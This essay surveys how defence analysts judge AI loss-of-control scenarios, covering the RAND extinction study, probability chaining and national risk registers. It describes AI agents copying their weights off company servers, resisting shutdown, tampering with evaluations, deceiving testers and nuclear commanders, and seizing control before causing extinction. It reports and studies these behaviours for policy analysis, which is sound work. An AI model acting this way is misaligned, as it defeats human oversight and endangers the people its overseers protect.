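# How Defence Analysts Judge Speculative Technology Scenarios and the Analogies Used to Test Them

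## Defence analysts and threats without precedent

Defence analysts study threats to a country's security and advise the officials who decide how to respond. Most of these threats, such as missiles, spies and terrorist cells, have a history that analysts can use as evidence, but for a few that record is thin or missing. No AI system has escaped human control on a scale that endangered a country, and no two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war, yet governments want to know how worried they should be about either. In such cases, analysts trace the steps that could lead to the event, rate how bad it would be, estimate how likely it is, act it out with officials around a table, and compare it with events that do have a history.

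All of these methods start from a scenario, a chain of events that could happen, which the analyst describes for study and not as a forecast. In its official lexicon of risk terms, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) calls a scenario that has occurred an incident.

Much of the current argument is about loss of control, a scenario in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In active loss of control, the system undermines human control, whether or not it aims to. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Some definitions are much wider, such as the one in a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It includes a system behaving contrary to human instruction, which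 read literally would cover a chatbot that ignores a request. So analysts who disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened may only be using different definitions.

### Who the analysts are and who pays them

Intelligence officers write assessments for political leaders and lawmakers. Military planners work out what forces and weapons a country would need in a given war. Wargame designers build exercises in which officers and officials try out decisions. Researchers at institutes outside government work alongside them. RAND began as a US Air Force project in the 1940s and still does much of its work under federal contract. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a Washington think tank that gets funding from governments, companies and foundations. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit founded in 2020, works on cyber security, nuclear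 risk and AI.

Describing analysts as "outside government" needs some qualification, because people move in and out of it. Steven Kelly, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) paper on loss of control with two co-authors, retired from the FBI and served on the staff of the National Security Council before he joined the institute. *AI and the Future of National Security*, IST's September 2026 survey, drew on 111 people with similar backgrounds: current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts.

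The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for that survey. It also paid for a long study of AI and global risk by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for a paper on loss of control by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST and the Federation both state that the conclusions are the authors' own, and nothing suggests otherwise. But a funder can shape a field by choosing which questions get studied, even if it doesn't influence the answers. In IST's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's lead on AI and national security called the work a "wake up call for policymakers". Government contracts may also steer research toward questions that officials already have in mind.

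Analysts' judgements about these threats inform decisions about what to buy, what to forbid, which plans to write and which dangers to fund first. The 2025 Senate bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the risk of losing control of AI. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, worked through AI futures ranging from a stall in progress to a "rogue" superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, draws policy recommendations from the workshop, including international cooperation to prevent uncontrollable systems.

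### Possible, plausible, likely, severe

People who call a scenario "realistic" may mean any of four things, and they can easily shift from one meaning to another. In one scenario, for example, a company runs an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on its own servers. The agent copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to a machine outside the company. The copy keeps running there, and the company cannot find or stop it.

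Nothing in physics or computing rules out sending an AI model's weights over a network and running them on a computer elsewhere, because the weights are a file. But possibility is a very easy test to pass, so showing that a scenario is possible adds almost nothing to its credibility.

Plausibility also requires a coherent causal path from present conditions to the event. Here the agent would need access to the weights, a way past the company's limits on outgoing traffic, a machine with enough of the right chips, a way to pay for it, and several hours unnoticed. An analyst can look for evidence on each step. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for instance, list copying weights to external servers among the behaviours that researchers have documented, which supports one step but provides little evidence that the agent could obtain the chips or pay for the machine. *Plausibility indications in future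 scenarios* (2013), a journal article that works through scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, sets the threshold at enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable".

Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. Two analysts could agree on every step of the path to the event and still disagree about its likelihood, with one putting it at one in a thousand over the next five years and the other at one in ten. Either estimate is consistent with calling the scenario plausible.

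Severity also has to be judged separately, because the harm depends on what happens after the escape. The copy might sit on a rented server until someone notices the unpaid bill, or it might break into hospital networks. DHS makes the related point that an event's indirect consequences may be greater and last longer than its direct ones.

Even people who take part in scenario exercises have trouble distinguishing "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked participants to give extreme values for the outcomes of a set of driving forces. Some were asked for values that were extreme "yet still probable", and others for values that were extreme "yet still plausible". The two groups gave similar values. Readers of a defence report may well take "plausible" to mean "probable", even if its author did not intend that.

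Specialists disagree on how sharply to separate plausibility from probability. The oil company Shell kept probabilities out of its scenario planning in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoning that they presuppose a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Other methods require a probability for every scenario. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, regard the either/or choice as unhelpful and argue for combining the two. Analysts who combine them can still specify which one a given sentence is about, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota do. They set aside the search for the most likely future, include scenarios that look unlikely or extreme, and ask of them, "What if they occurred?"

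Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five percent probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. They argue that the harm would be so great that a small chance suffices. They are not estimating that the chance is five percent, but readers could easily mistake the figure for an estimate.

### Capability and intent

The customary test of a threat puts two questions about an adversary. Can it do harm, and does it want to? In the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) the test takes the form of a product:

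Threat = Intent × Capability

Threat is the product of capability and intent, so it is zero if either is zero. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners do not worry about them because they see no intent. A sect that wants a nuclear bomb but has neither uranium nor engineers lacks the capability. Threat then goes into a larger product, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where vulnerability means the weaknesses that let the threat through and consequence means the harm. The Federation warns against taking this equation literally, because adversaries adapt to defences and so the factors do not stay independent.

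The test works well for much of what worries people about AI. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* puts malevolent people who use AI to make pathogens or cyber weapons under the same heading as AI models that deceive their developers and evade control. The first danger, misuse, involves an ordinary adversary and motive, and AI only raises the adversary's capability. In IST's survey, 72% of respondents placed misuse among their top three concerns. They may have ranked it so high because it is the greater danger, or partly because it fits the kind of threat assessment they have done throughout their careers. We can't tell which from the ranking alone.

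Loss of control fits the form badly because there may be no state or group behind it. Defense One (2026) reports that the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment gave AI far more prominence in 2026 than in the two years before, but treated it less as a discrete actor than it did China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or terrorist groups. Analysts can read a hostile government's doctrine, count its missiles and listen for its orders, but they have no enemy to watch when a company loses control of its own model. When the loss is passive, people hand over a long series of decisions to AI one at a time, and there may be no single moment at which control was lost.

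Motive is even harder to assess. DHS defines intent as a state of mind or a desire to achieve an objective, and it is an open question whether an AI system has either. Some researchers offer convergent instrumental goals as a substitute, meaning that very different objectives call for similar intermediate steps. A system tasked with raising a factory's output will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources, so it might resist shutdown or acquire resources without any hostility. In controlled tests, some models have resisted shutdown or tampered with the conditions of their own evaluation. Critics reply, as the Federation of American Scientists records, that many of these tests use artificial settings and explicit goal prompts, and that a model that produces a behaviour under such conditions is not necessarily likely to produce it unprompted in ordinary use. The experiments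 therefore provide some evidence of capability but little evidence of intent.

The gap also affects policy. Deterrence, the main tool of nuclear strategy, works on an adversary that perceives a risk and responds to threats. According to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*, a group at the US nuclear weapons laboratory argues that a rogue AI would lack those incentives and so fall outside existing deterrence frameworks.

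An analyst might set intent aside and treat loss of control as a hazard, like a flood or a burst dam. DHS allows this, defining "threat" for hazards other than deliberate attacks as the likelihood that the hazard will appear. For natural hazards, analysts usually estimate that likelihood from the frequency of past cases, but loss of control has almost no past cases to count. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. By September, in the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the survey, Tkeshelashvili was citing recent cybersecurity incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models". The phenomenon is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, but a few limited incidents are not enough to estimate a rate for the catastrophic version. DHS says that counting past cases generally cannot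 yield a precise probability for new or rare events. Analysts must instead rely on subjective probability, a judgement of how strongly the evidence supports a belief.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to fill the gap with accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. Those fields have records, but their machines behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The hazard model has a similar limitation. DHS classes technological hazards with natural ones as "non-adaptive", meaning that they do not change in reaction to the measures people take against them. Some AI models, however, already behave differently when they detect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Loss of control may therefore combine a flood's lack of malice with some of an adversary's responsiveness, and neither standard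 category covers both.

This reflects a dispute about what AI is. The Federation describes one camp that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology, in which people and institutions remain the actors, and another that expects AI systems to become actors themselves. Warnings about loss of control look exaggerated on the first view, while on the second a threat assessment that lists only human adversaries is incomplete. Both views are found in defence circles. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk to AI researchers and security specialists in Washington, Kelly asked whether AI itself might become a national security threat, and mentioned that some people at the gathering remained sceptical of loss-of-control scenarios.

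### Two comparisons

When a case has no precedent, analysts compare it with a set of past cases, called a reference class. Their choice of reference class strongly affects what they expect. For example, someone who likens AI to electricity expects a different future from someone who likens it to an alien species. Two comparisons recur in arguments about whether defence analysts should take loss of control seriously.

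One analogy is with war between great powers. Military staffs and research institutes have long studied such a war, even though nuclear-armed powers have never fought one another on that scale. They use wargames, exercises in which opposing players make decisions whose results shape the next turn. People who draw this analogy argue that a lack of precedent should not stop analysts from studying other catastrophes either. Exercises on AI have often been simpler tabletop exercises, guided discussions in which participants play officials responding to a scripted crisis. IST has run two that included elements of a loss-of-control incident.

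The other comparison is with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. People once called them science fiction. The US Department of Defense now has a directive on them, 3000.09, and Kelly points to missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's close-in guns as cases where humans decide too slowly and militaries want more autonomy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complain that people in AI policy often place loss of control "closer to science fiction scenarios". The comparison is meant to show that armed forces have already built, bought and regulated something that was once called science fiction.

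## Tracing the steps a scenario would require

An analyst can judge whether a scenario is plausible by stating its outcome exactly, working backwards through everything that would have to be true for it to happen, and looking for a requirement that probably could not hold. For example, if an AI agent copies its weights to an outside machine, the copy will still be running a month later only if somebody or something has paid for the machine all that month and nobody at the hosting firm has switched it off. A company that cannot stop the weights from leaving may still be able to stop the copy from running by blocking the payment.

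The steps a scenario requires depend largely on which outcome the analyst chooses as its end point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often confuse. In extinction, no human is left alive. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but can never regain any real influence over where civilisation is going.

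Extinction scenarios need the most explanation. Harm has to start, spread across the world and outrun attempts to stop it. Survival and recovery then have to fail among populations that live far apart in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for each step. Evidence that an AI system could black out a power grid supports an early step but has little bearing on whether anyone would be alive ten years later.

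### The RAND extinction study

RAND applied this method to AI in May 2025, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project, also describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking for one convincing scenario.

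The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of the whole species, not a global catastrophe with survivors. The three routes they examined were nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer describes an analysis by three people, not a contest between players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the work wargaming.

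The report finds that the nuclear war scenario fails at the step from launch to extinction. It considers three ways AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons: a government might build AI into its decision-making, an AI might deceive the people with authority over the weapons, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. But even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route, though the war would still be a cataclysm.

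The conclusion about disease is less firm. Vermeer calculates the effect of a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people. More than 800,000 of the world's little over eight billion people would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

That calculation could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that everybody catches the disease, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, which would raise the number of survivors. On the other hand, 800,000 people scattered at random would be too dispersed to form a population. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them, and a town of 5,000 would more likely than not have none. The report also notes that a much reduced humanity would be more exposed to the next natural disaster.

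The RAND team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly. The next step is the weak one, because someone or something would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". In Scientific American, Vermeer calls it a plausible risk. The two statements are compatible because a scenario can be coherent even when its likelihood is unknown.

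On climate, the team concluded that faster ordinary warming would still leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to organise manufacturing on a very large scale and hide it from international monitoring.

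Across the three routes, the team identified four things that an AI would need:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or weapons launchers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running once there are no people left to maintain it.

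They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, so with today's infrastructure, an AI that killed most of humanity would probably shut itself down before it could kill the rest. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but does not rule it out, and says somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

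It is unclear whether the hypothesis held, because the team found a route to extinction but could not show what part AI would play in it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to reject, since it puts the whole burden of proof on those who claim there is a threat. And examining three routes cannot establish that no route exists. The study is strongest where it identifies a physical limit, such as the number of warheads, and weaker where it relies on what people would notice or prevent.

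### Control before extinction

The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory argues that the study tests the wrong step, because people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone they want to rule. By its figures, German bombers killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million, when they destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, and the country surrendered. An AI, or people led by one, would likewise need only to show enough strength and break enough of the resistance. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

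If this is right, several of RAND's requirements weaken. Vermeer's team argued that nobody could heat the planet enough to cause human extinction by accident, because doing so would require hiding the effort from human observers for years. An AI that already governed would not need to hide, and it could spend a century building the robots that would maintain it. It might not even need extinction as an objective, if it changed the atmosphere for some other purpose without regard for the people living there.

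Rotterdam is a weak precedent, though. The figure of 0.01 percent leaves out the Dutch soldiers who had died in the preceding days and, above all, the German army already in the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, when foreign armies drove the Germans out. The Observatory could answer that a world under a single AI would have no foreign armies, but unlimited time still depends on permanent control, which needs its own argument.

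Vermeer's later RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), starts from a rogue AI that has spread around the world and examines three extreme responses that the United States could attempt alone: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system. None of them looks reliable to him, and he concludes that prevention is paramount. This gives the Observatory some support from inside RAND. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and everything non-technical, so he has not shown that people could never regain control.

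In a comment under the Observatory's reply, one reader defends the original study by arguing that RAND deliberately limited it to techniques capable of killing everyone, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changes the question. Vermeer had indeed said that societal collapse was not enough for his purposes. This defence works for the study's results on warheads and pathogens. It works less well for the headline conclusion that AI would find it very hard to kill us all, because readers will take that to cover every order of events, including the one in which humans lose control first.

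The same step-by-step work looks quite different when the outcome is permanent disempowerment, which Moon, the third author of the extinction study, has since examined. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats decisions as the work of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the matter, and minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them. If the board starts to adopt whatever an AI system recommends, the only minimal decisive coalition is the system by itself. Moon and Boudreaux identify the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

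They describe three ways this outcome could come about. People may lose their role in decisions, AI systems may gain votes, or AI systems may choose which options reach the people who vote. None of these involves a pathogen or a warhead, and nobody has to intend the result. Hardly any of the obstacles to extinction that RAND found would hinder this outcome.

Vermeer also argues that the mere possibility of extinction is not a reason to stop developing AI. A shutdown would make sense, he says, only if people cared little about AI's benefits, but they care a great deal, and he would not give those benefits up to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would help whatever the cause of the danger: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and AI-safety research that also reduces smaller and more certain harms.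 The Observatory calls this "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible, noting that the report itself treats AI deception of nuclear commanders as a serious risk.

Tracing the steps cannot settle that disagreement, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the benefits are worth. The RAND team chose not to forecast that likelihood. Vermeer's argument is also against giving AI up, whereas a temporary pause would delay the benefits without forfeiting them. Opponents of a pause would need a further argument about the harm caused by the delay.

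### Multiplying the steps

Analysts who do want a number often give each step a probability and multiply. Suppose that a scenario needs four steps and that each has a probability of 0.3. If the steps are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one makes no difference to the chance of the others, the probability of all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or about 1 in 123. But steps in a real scenario usually affect one another. The general rule multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

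P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If the first step still has a probability of 0.3 but its occurrence makes each of the others 0.8 likely, the result is

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1536

or roughly 0.15, which is nineteen times higher. What makes this treacherous is that the separate estimates may be identical in the two cases. If a later step has a chance of 0.8 when the first occurs and about 0.086 when it does not, its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086, which is 0.3 again. An analyst who asks four specialists about one step each could get four accurate answers of 0.3, multiply them, and be wrong by a factor of nineteen.

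Analysts have to judge whether RAND's four capabilities go together by looking at how an AI would acquire them. A system that is good at persuading people could probably persuade them to give it control of physical systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before such a catastrophe became possible: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. One advance in general ability might improve all five. Running without human maintainers is different because it also requires robots, power stations and factories, which take time to build however clever the AI is.

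Carlsmith faced this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which assigns probabilities to a chain of premises leading to catastrophe by 2070. He warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises having come true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise lowers the overall estimate. Someone who never goes above 0.9 will give a scenario at most 0.35 if it is described in ten steps, and at most 0.12 if the same scenario is described in twenty. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". But Carlsmith also warns that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much has to happen for the scenario to come true.

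*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of seven events that would have to occur before AI could do nearly all valuable human work cheaply. Multiplying this many probabilities tends to give a small number. Seven events at even odds give 0.0078, already below one percent. The authors ask whether their framework is a trick, and admit that small results are "nearly guaranteed" once a reader accepts a product of many uncertain factors. To guard against this, they estimate each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For instance, they think the world is substantially more likely to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today if the preceding steps have succeeded than if one knows nothing about those steps.

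They also note that their probabilities for the research steps would be substantially higher if the deadline were 2100. A chain of steps therefore has no definite probability unless it has a date. Whether a step "fails" also depends on the date. RAND's finding on nuclear war refers in part to existing constraints, so an analyst who relies on it in 2035 will have to check whether they still exist.

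### Several routes to the same end

Requirements multiply within a route, but separate routes add to the total. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all three fail. If each has a probability of 0.0081, that gives

1 − (0.9919 × 0.9919 × 0.9919) = 0.024

which is nearly three times the figure for one route. If each has a probability of 0.15, the total is about 0.39.

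Routes to the same outcome are seldom independent, because they tend to share requirements. All of RAND's routes need the same four capabilities. The table below compares two cases in which each route has a probability of 0.06. In the first, the routes share no requirements. In the second, they all depend on one requirement with a probability of 0.3, and once it is met, each route has an independent 0.2 chance of succeeding.

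| Number of routes | Total if nothing is shared | Total with a shared requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The total in the right-hand column can never exceed 0.3, however many routes one adds. This partly answers another complaint by the Observatory, that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three methods. If the four capabilities are necessary for any method, they also limit methods nobody has thought of. The complaint then depends on whether they are necessary, and the Observatory's point about taking control first gives some reason to doubt that concealment, at least, always is.

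The shared requirement is also the best place to put a barrier. With three routes, closing one completely lowers the total in the right-hand column from 0.146 to 0.108, while halving the chance of the shared requirement lowers it to 0.073. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers. They argue that blocking an essential transition reduces the risk from that pathway, but that any claim about the overall risk must account for alternative pathways and the vulnerabilities they share.

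This arithmetic would underestimate the danger because it adds up the routes as if an attacker had to pick one. The RAND report observes that an adversary might use several methods together, so that each has less to accomplish. For example, a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if another method were then used against the survivors.

All of these numbers are conditional on the reasoning that produced them. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) asks what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability if its argument is sound, and the reader has to allow for the possibility that it is not:

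P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of X at 0.0081, is 90 percent sure of the reasoning, and thinks the probability would be 0.1 if the reasoning is wrong. The total is 0.9 × 0.0081 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.017, and more than half of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Multiplying in more steps cannot bring the total below the 0.01 that this possibility contributes. A very high estimate has the same problem, since a flaw in its argument would usually lower the number.

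### Counting steps as an argument

People often judge a scenario unlikely because it has many steps, without working out their combined probability. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the many physical limits and constraints it would have to overcome. This is a fair reason for doubt if the constraints are real and separate. But a single ability could overcome most of them, leaving only two or three, and the number of obstacles also depends on how finely whoever writes the list divides the problem.

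People who warn of disaster seem to rely on longer arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, have said about the dangers of AI. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, more than optimistic or neutral ones. This does not establish that the pessimists are less likely to be right, even though more of what they say has to be true. For 76 percent of all conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, so the count also reflects how the researchers filled the gaps. Pessimists may also spell out more because they expect their listeners to object.

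The opposite mistake is to accept a scenario because each of its steps sounds reasonable. Four steps may each be likely, with a probability of 0.7, but if they are independent, the probability that all four happen is only 0.24. Similarly, research on AI models that deceive their testers makes one of RAND's four capabilities more credible, but it leaves some readers more convinced of the entire scenario, including the part about robots maintaining power stations.

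Hopeful scenarios also require a series of steps. "We would just switch it off" requires that somebody notices the danger in time, knows where the system is running, has the authority to act and can do without whatever else the machines were doing. Vermeer lists the steps for the electromagnetic pulse. The explosions would have to damage enough of the hardware, much of which is partly protected by the buildings around it. The United States would need enough weapons, perhaps 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulse would have to do more harm to the AI than to the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire despite seeing what looked exactly like a first strike. If each of these four assumptions had an independent 0.3 chance of holding, the plan would have a 0.0081 probability of working, the same as the probability of the four-step catastrophe.

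## Rating severity and setting warning signs

A government has to divide its money and attention among floods, terrorist attacks, pandemics and power cuts, so its analysts need a way to compare them. They usually write one scenario for each threat and score it for likelihood and impact. British officials do this for an internal security assessment and publish a version of it, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026*, which covers 95 risks.

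### One scale for unlike threats

The officials in charge of each risk begin with a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Cabinet Office guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later released, explains that without a common rule, analysts might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

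They then place the chance of that scenario in one of five bands: under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and over 25. They estimate the chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. They rate impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), considering seven kinds of harm, including economic cost and the loss of essential services. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities review the results.

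A future pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill is rated as having a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and an impact of 5. A national power outage has the same impact rating but is less likely. Government departments and local emergency planners use this information to write response plans, according to *Building resilience*, a review of the method that the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out for the Cabinet Office. New analysis can change a rating even if the danger stays the same. In 2026, officials raised the impact rating for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic after further analysis showed that it would affect essential services much more than they had expected.

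The method suits loss of control poorly, partly because its top impact band has no upper limit. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that catastrophic risks in the 2023 edition were those associated with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody in Britain would both score 5. Officials also leave out highly unlikely extremes, which may include the outcomes that make people afraid of losing control of AI. Leaving out extremes is sensible when deciding how many vaccines to stockpile, since no stockpile would help after an extinction.

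Officials class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They assess such risks separately, so the register does not put AI on this grid. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the technology department's own AI risk register already included it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

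### The UK method applied to AI in Australia

Australia has no national risk assessment. In 2025 Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for AI safeguards there, used the British method to ask 64 experts in AI, security, law and public policy to rate five threats. Its researchers summarised the study in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published in The Strategist, and gave fuller results in *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to the Australian government.

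An unreliable agent botches its task, perhaps by fabricating results. An unauthorised agent is competent but pursues something its user did not intend. In open-weight misuse, people strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Access to dangerous capabilities means a model helps somebody build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. In the researchers' loss-of-control scenario, a laboratory's model escapes containment, copies itself or improves itself beyond anyone's control.

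The table gives the share of experts who agreed with each statement. "Moderate" harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million, and "significant" harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

| Threat | At least 55% likely to cause moderate harm or worse within five years | Harm would be significant or worse | Government measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% | 80% |
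| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top risk to address, and thought it 40 to 50 percent likely to cause harm within five years. They thought loss of control was 10 to 20 percent likely, but the median expert expected it to be catastrophic if it happened, with more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. In The Strategist, the researchers conclude that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

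That comparison mixes two different probabilities. The British figure for a pandemic is the chance of the catastrophic scenario. The Australian figure is the chance of moderate harm or worse, and nine deaths would be enough to qualify. If that chance were 15 percent and half of such events were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 7.5 percent, still in the pandemic's band. If only one in five were catastrophic, it would be 3 percent, one band lower. The study's data can't show which share is closer, because the experts gave a single severity rating rather than the chance of each level of harm.

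The ratings of government measures are also opinions, and Good Ancestors was already arguing for an Australian AI law and safety institute. But its researchers explain the low ratings by pointing out that Australia has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aviation, while nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI.

### Degrees of loss of control

The British scale does not go high enough to distinguish a costly accident from the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, built a higher one from scenarios other people had written. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost.

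They placed each of the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever process it has set off. Both axes use the same cost estimate on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points to the severity score. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71. Human extinction, valued at about $550 trillion, scores 100.

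Stix and colleagues then divide the scale into three regions. A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great harm and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the machines offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation.

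The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from American homeland security practice. In 2011 DHS led an assessment that set the losses at which an event counts as national. The threshold was $100 million for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The choice makes no difference to their 12 scenarios, all of which cost far more, but it could matter for a real event. An AI system's attack on a power grid that caused $500 million in damage would be a national event by the DHS standard but only a deviation by Apollo's.

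Each scenario has the same score for severity and persistence, so all 12 lie along a diagonal and the scale effectively has one dimension. Stix and colleagues consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these scenarios, and they invite others to find a better method. But a copied model that ran for years on rented servers, resisted every attempt to remove it and did little damage would be highly persistent but not severe, and their method would give it a low score for both. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the graph excludes the gradual loss of influence modelled by Moon and Boudreaux.

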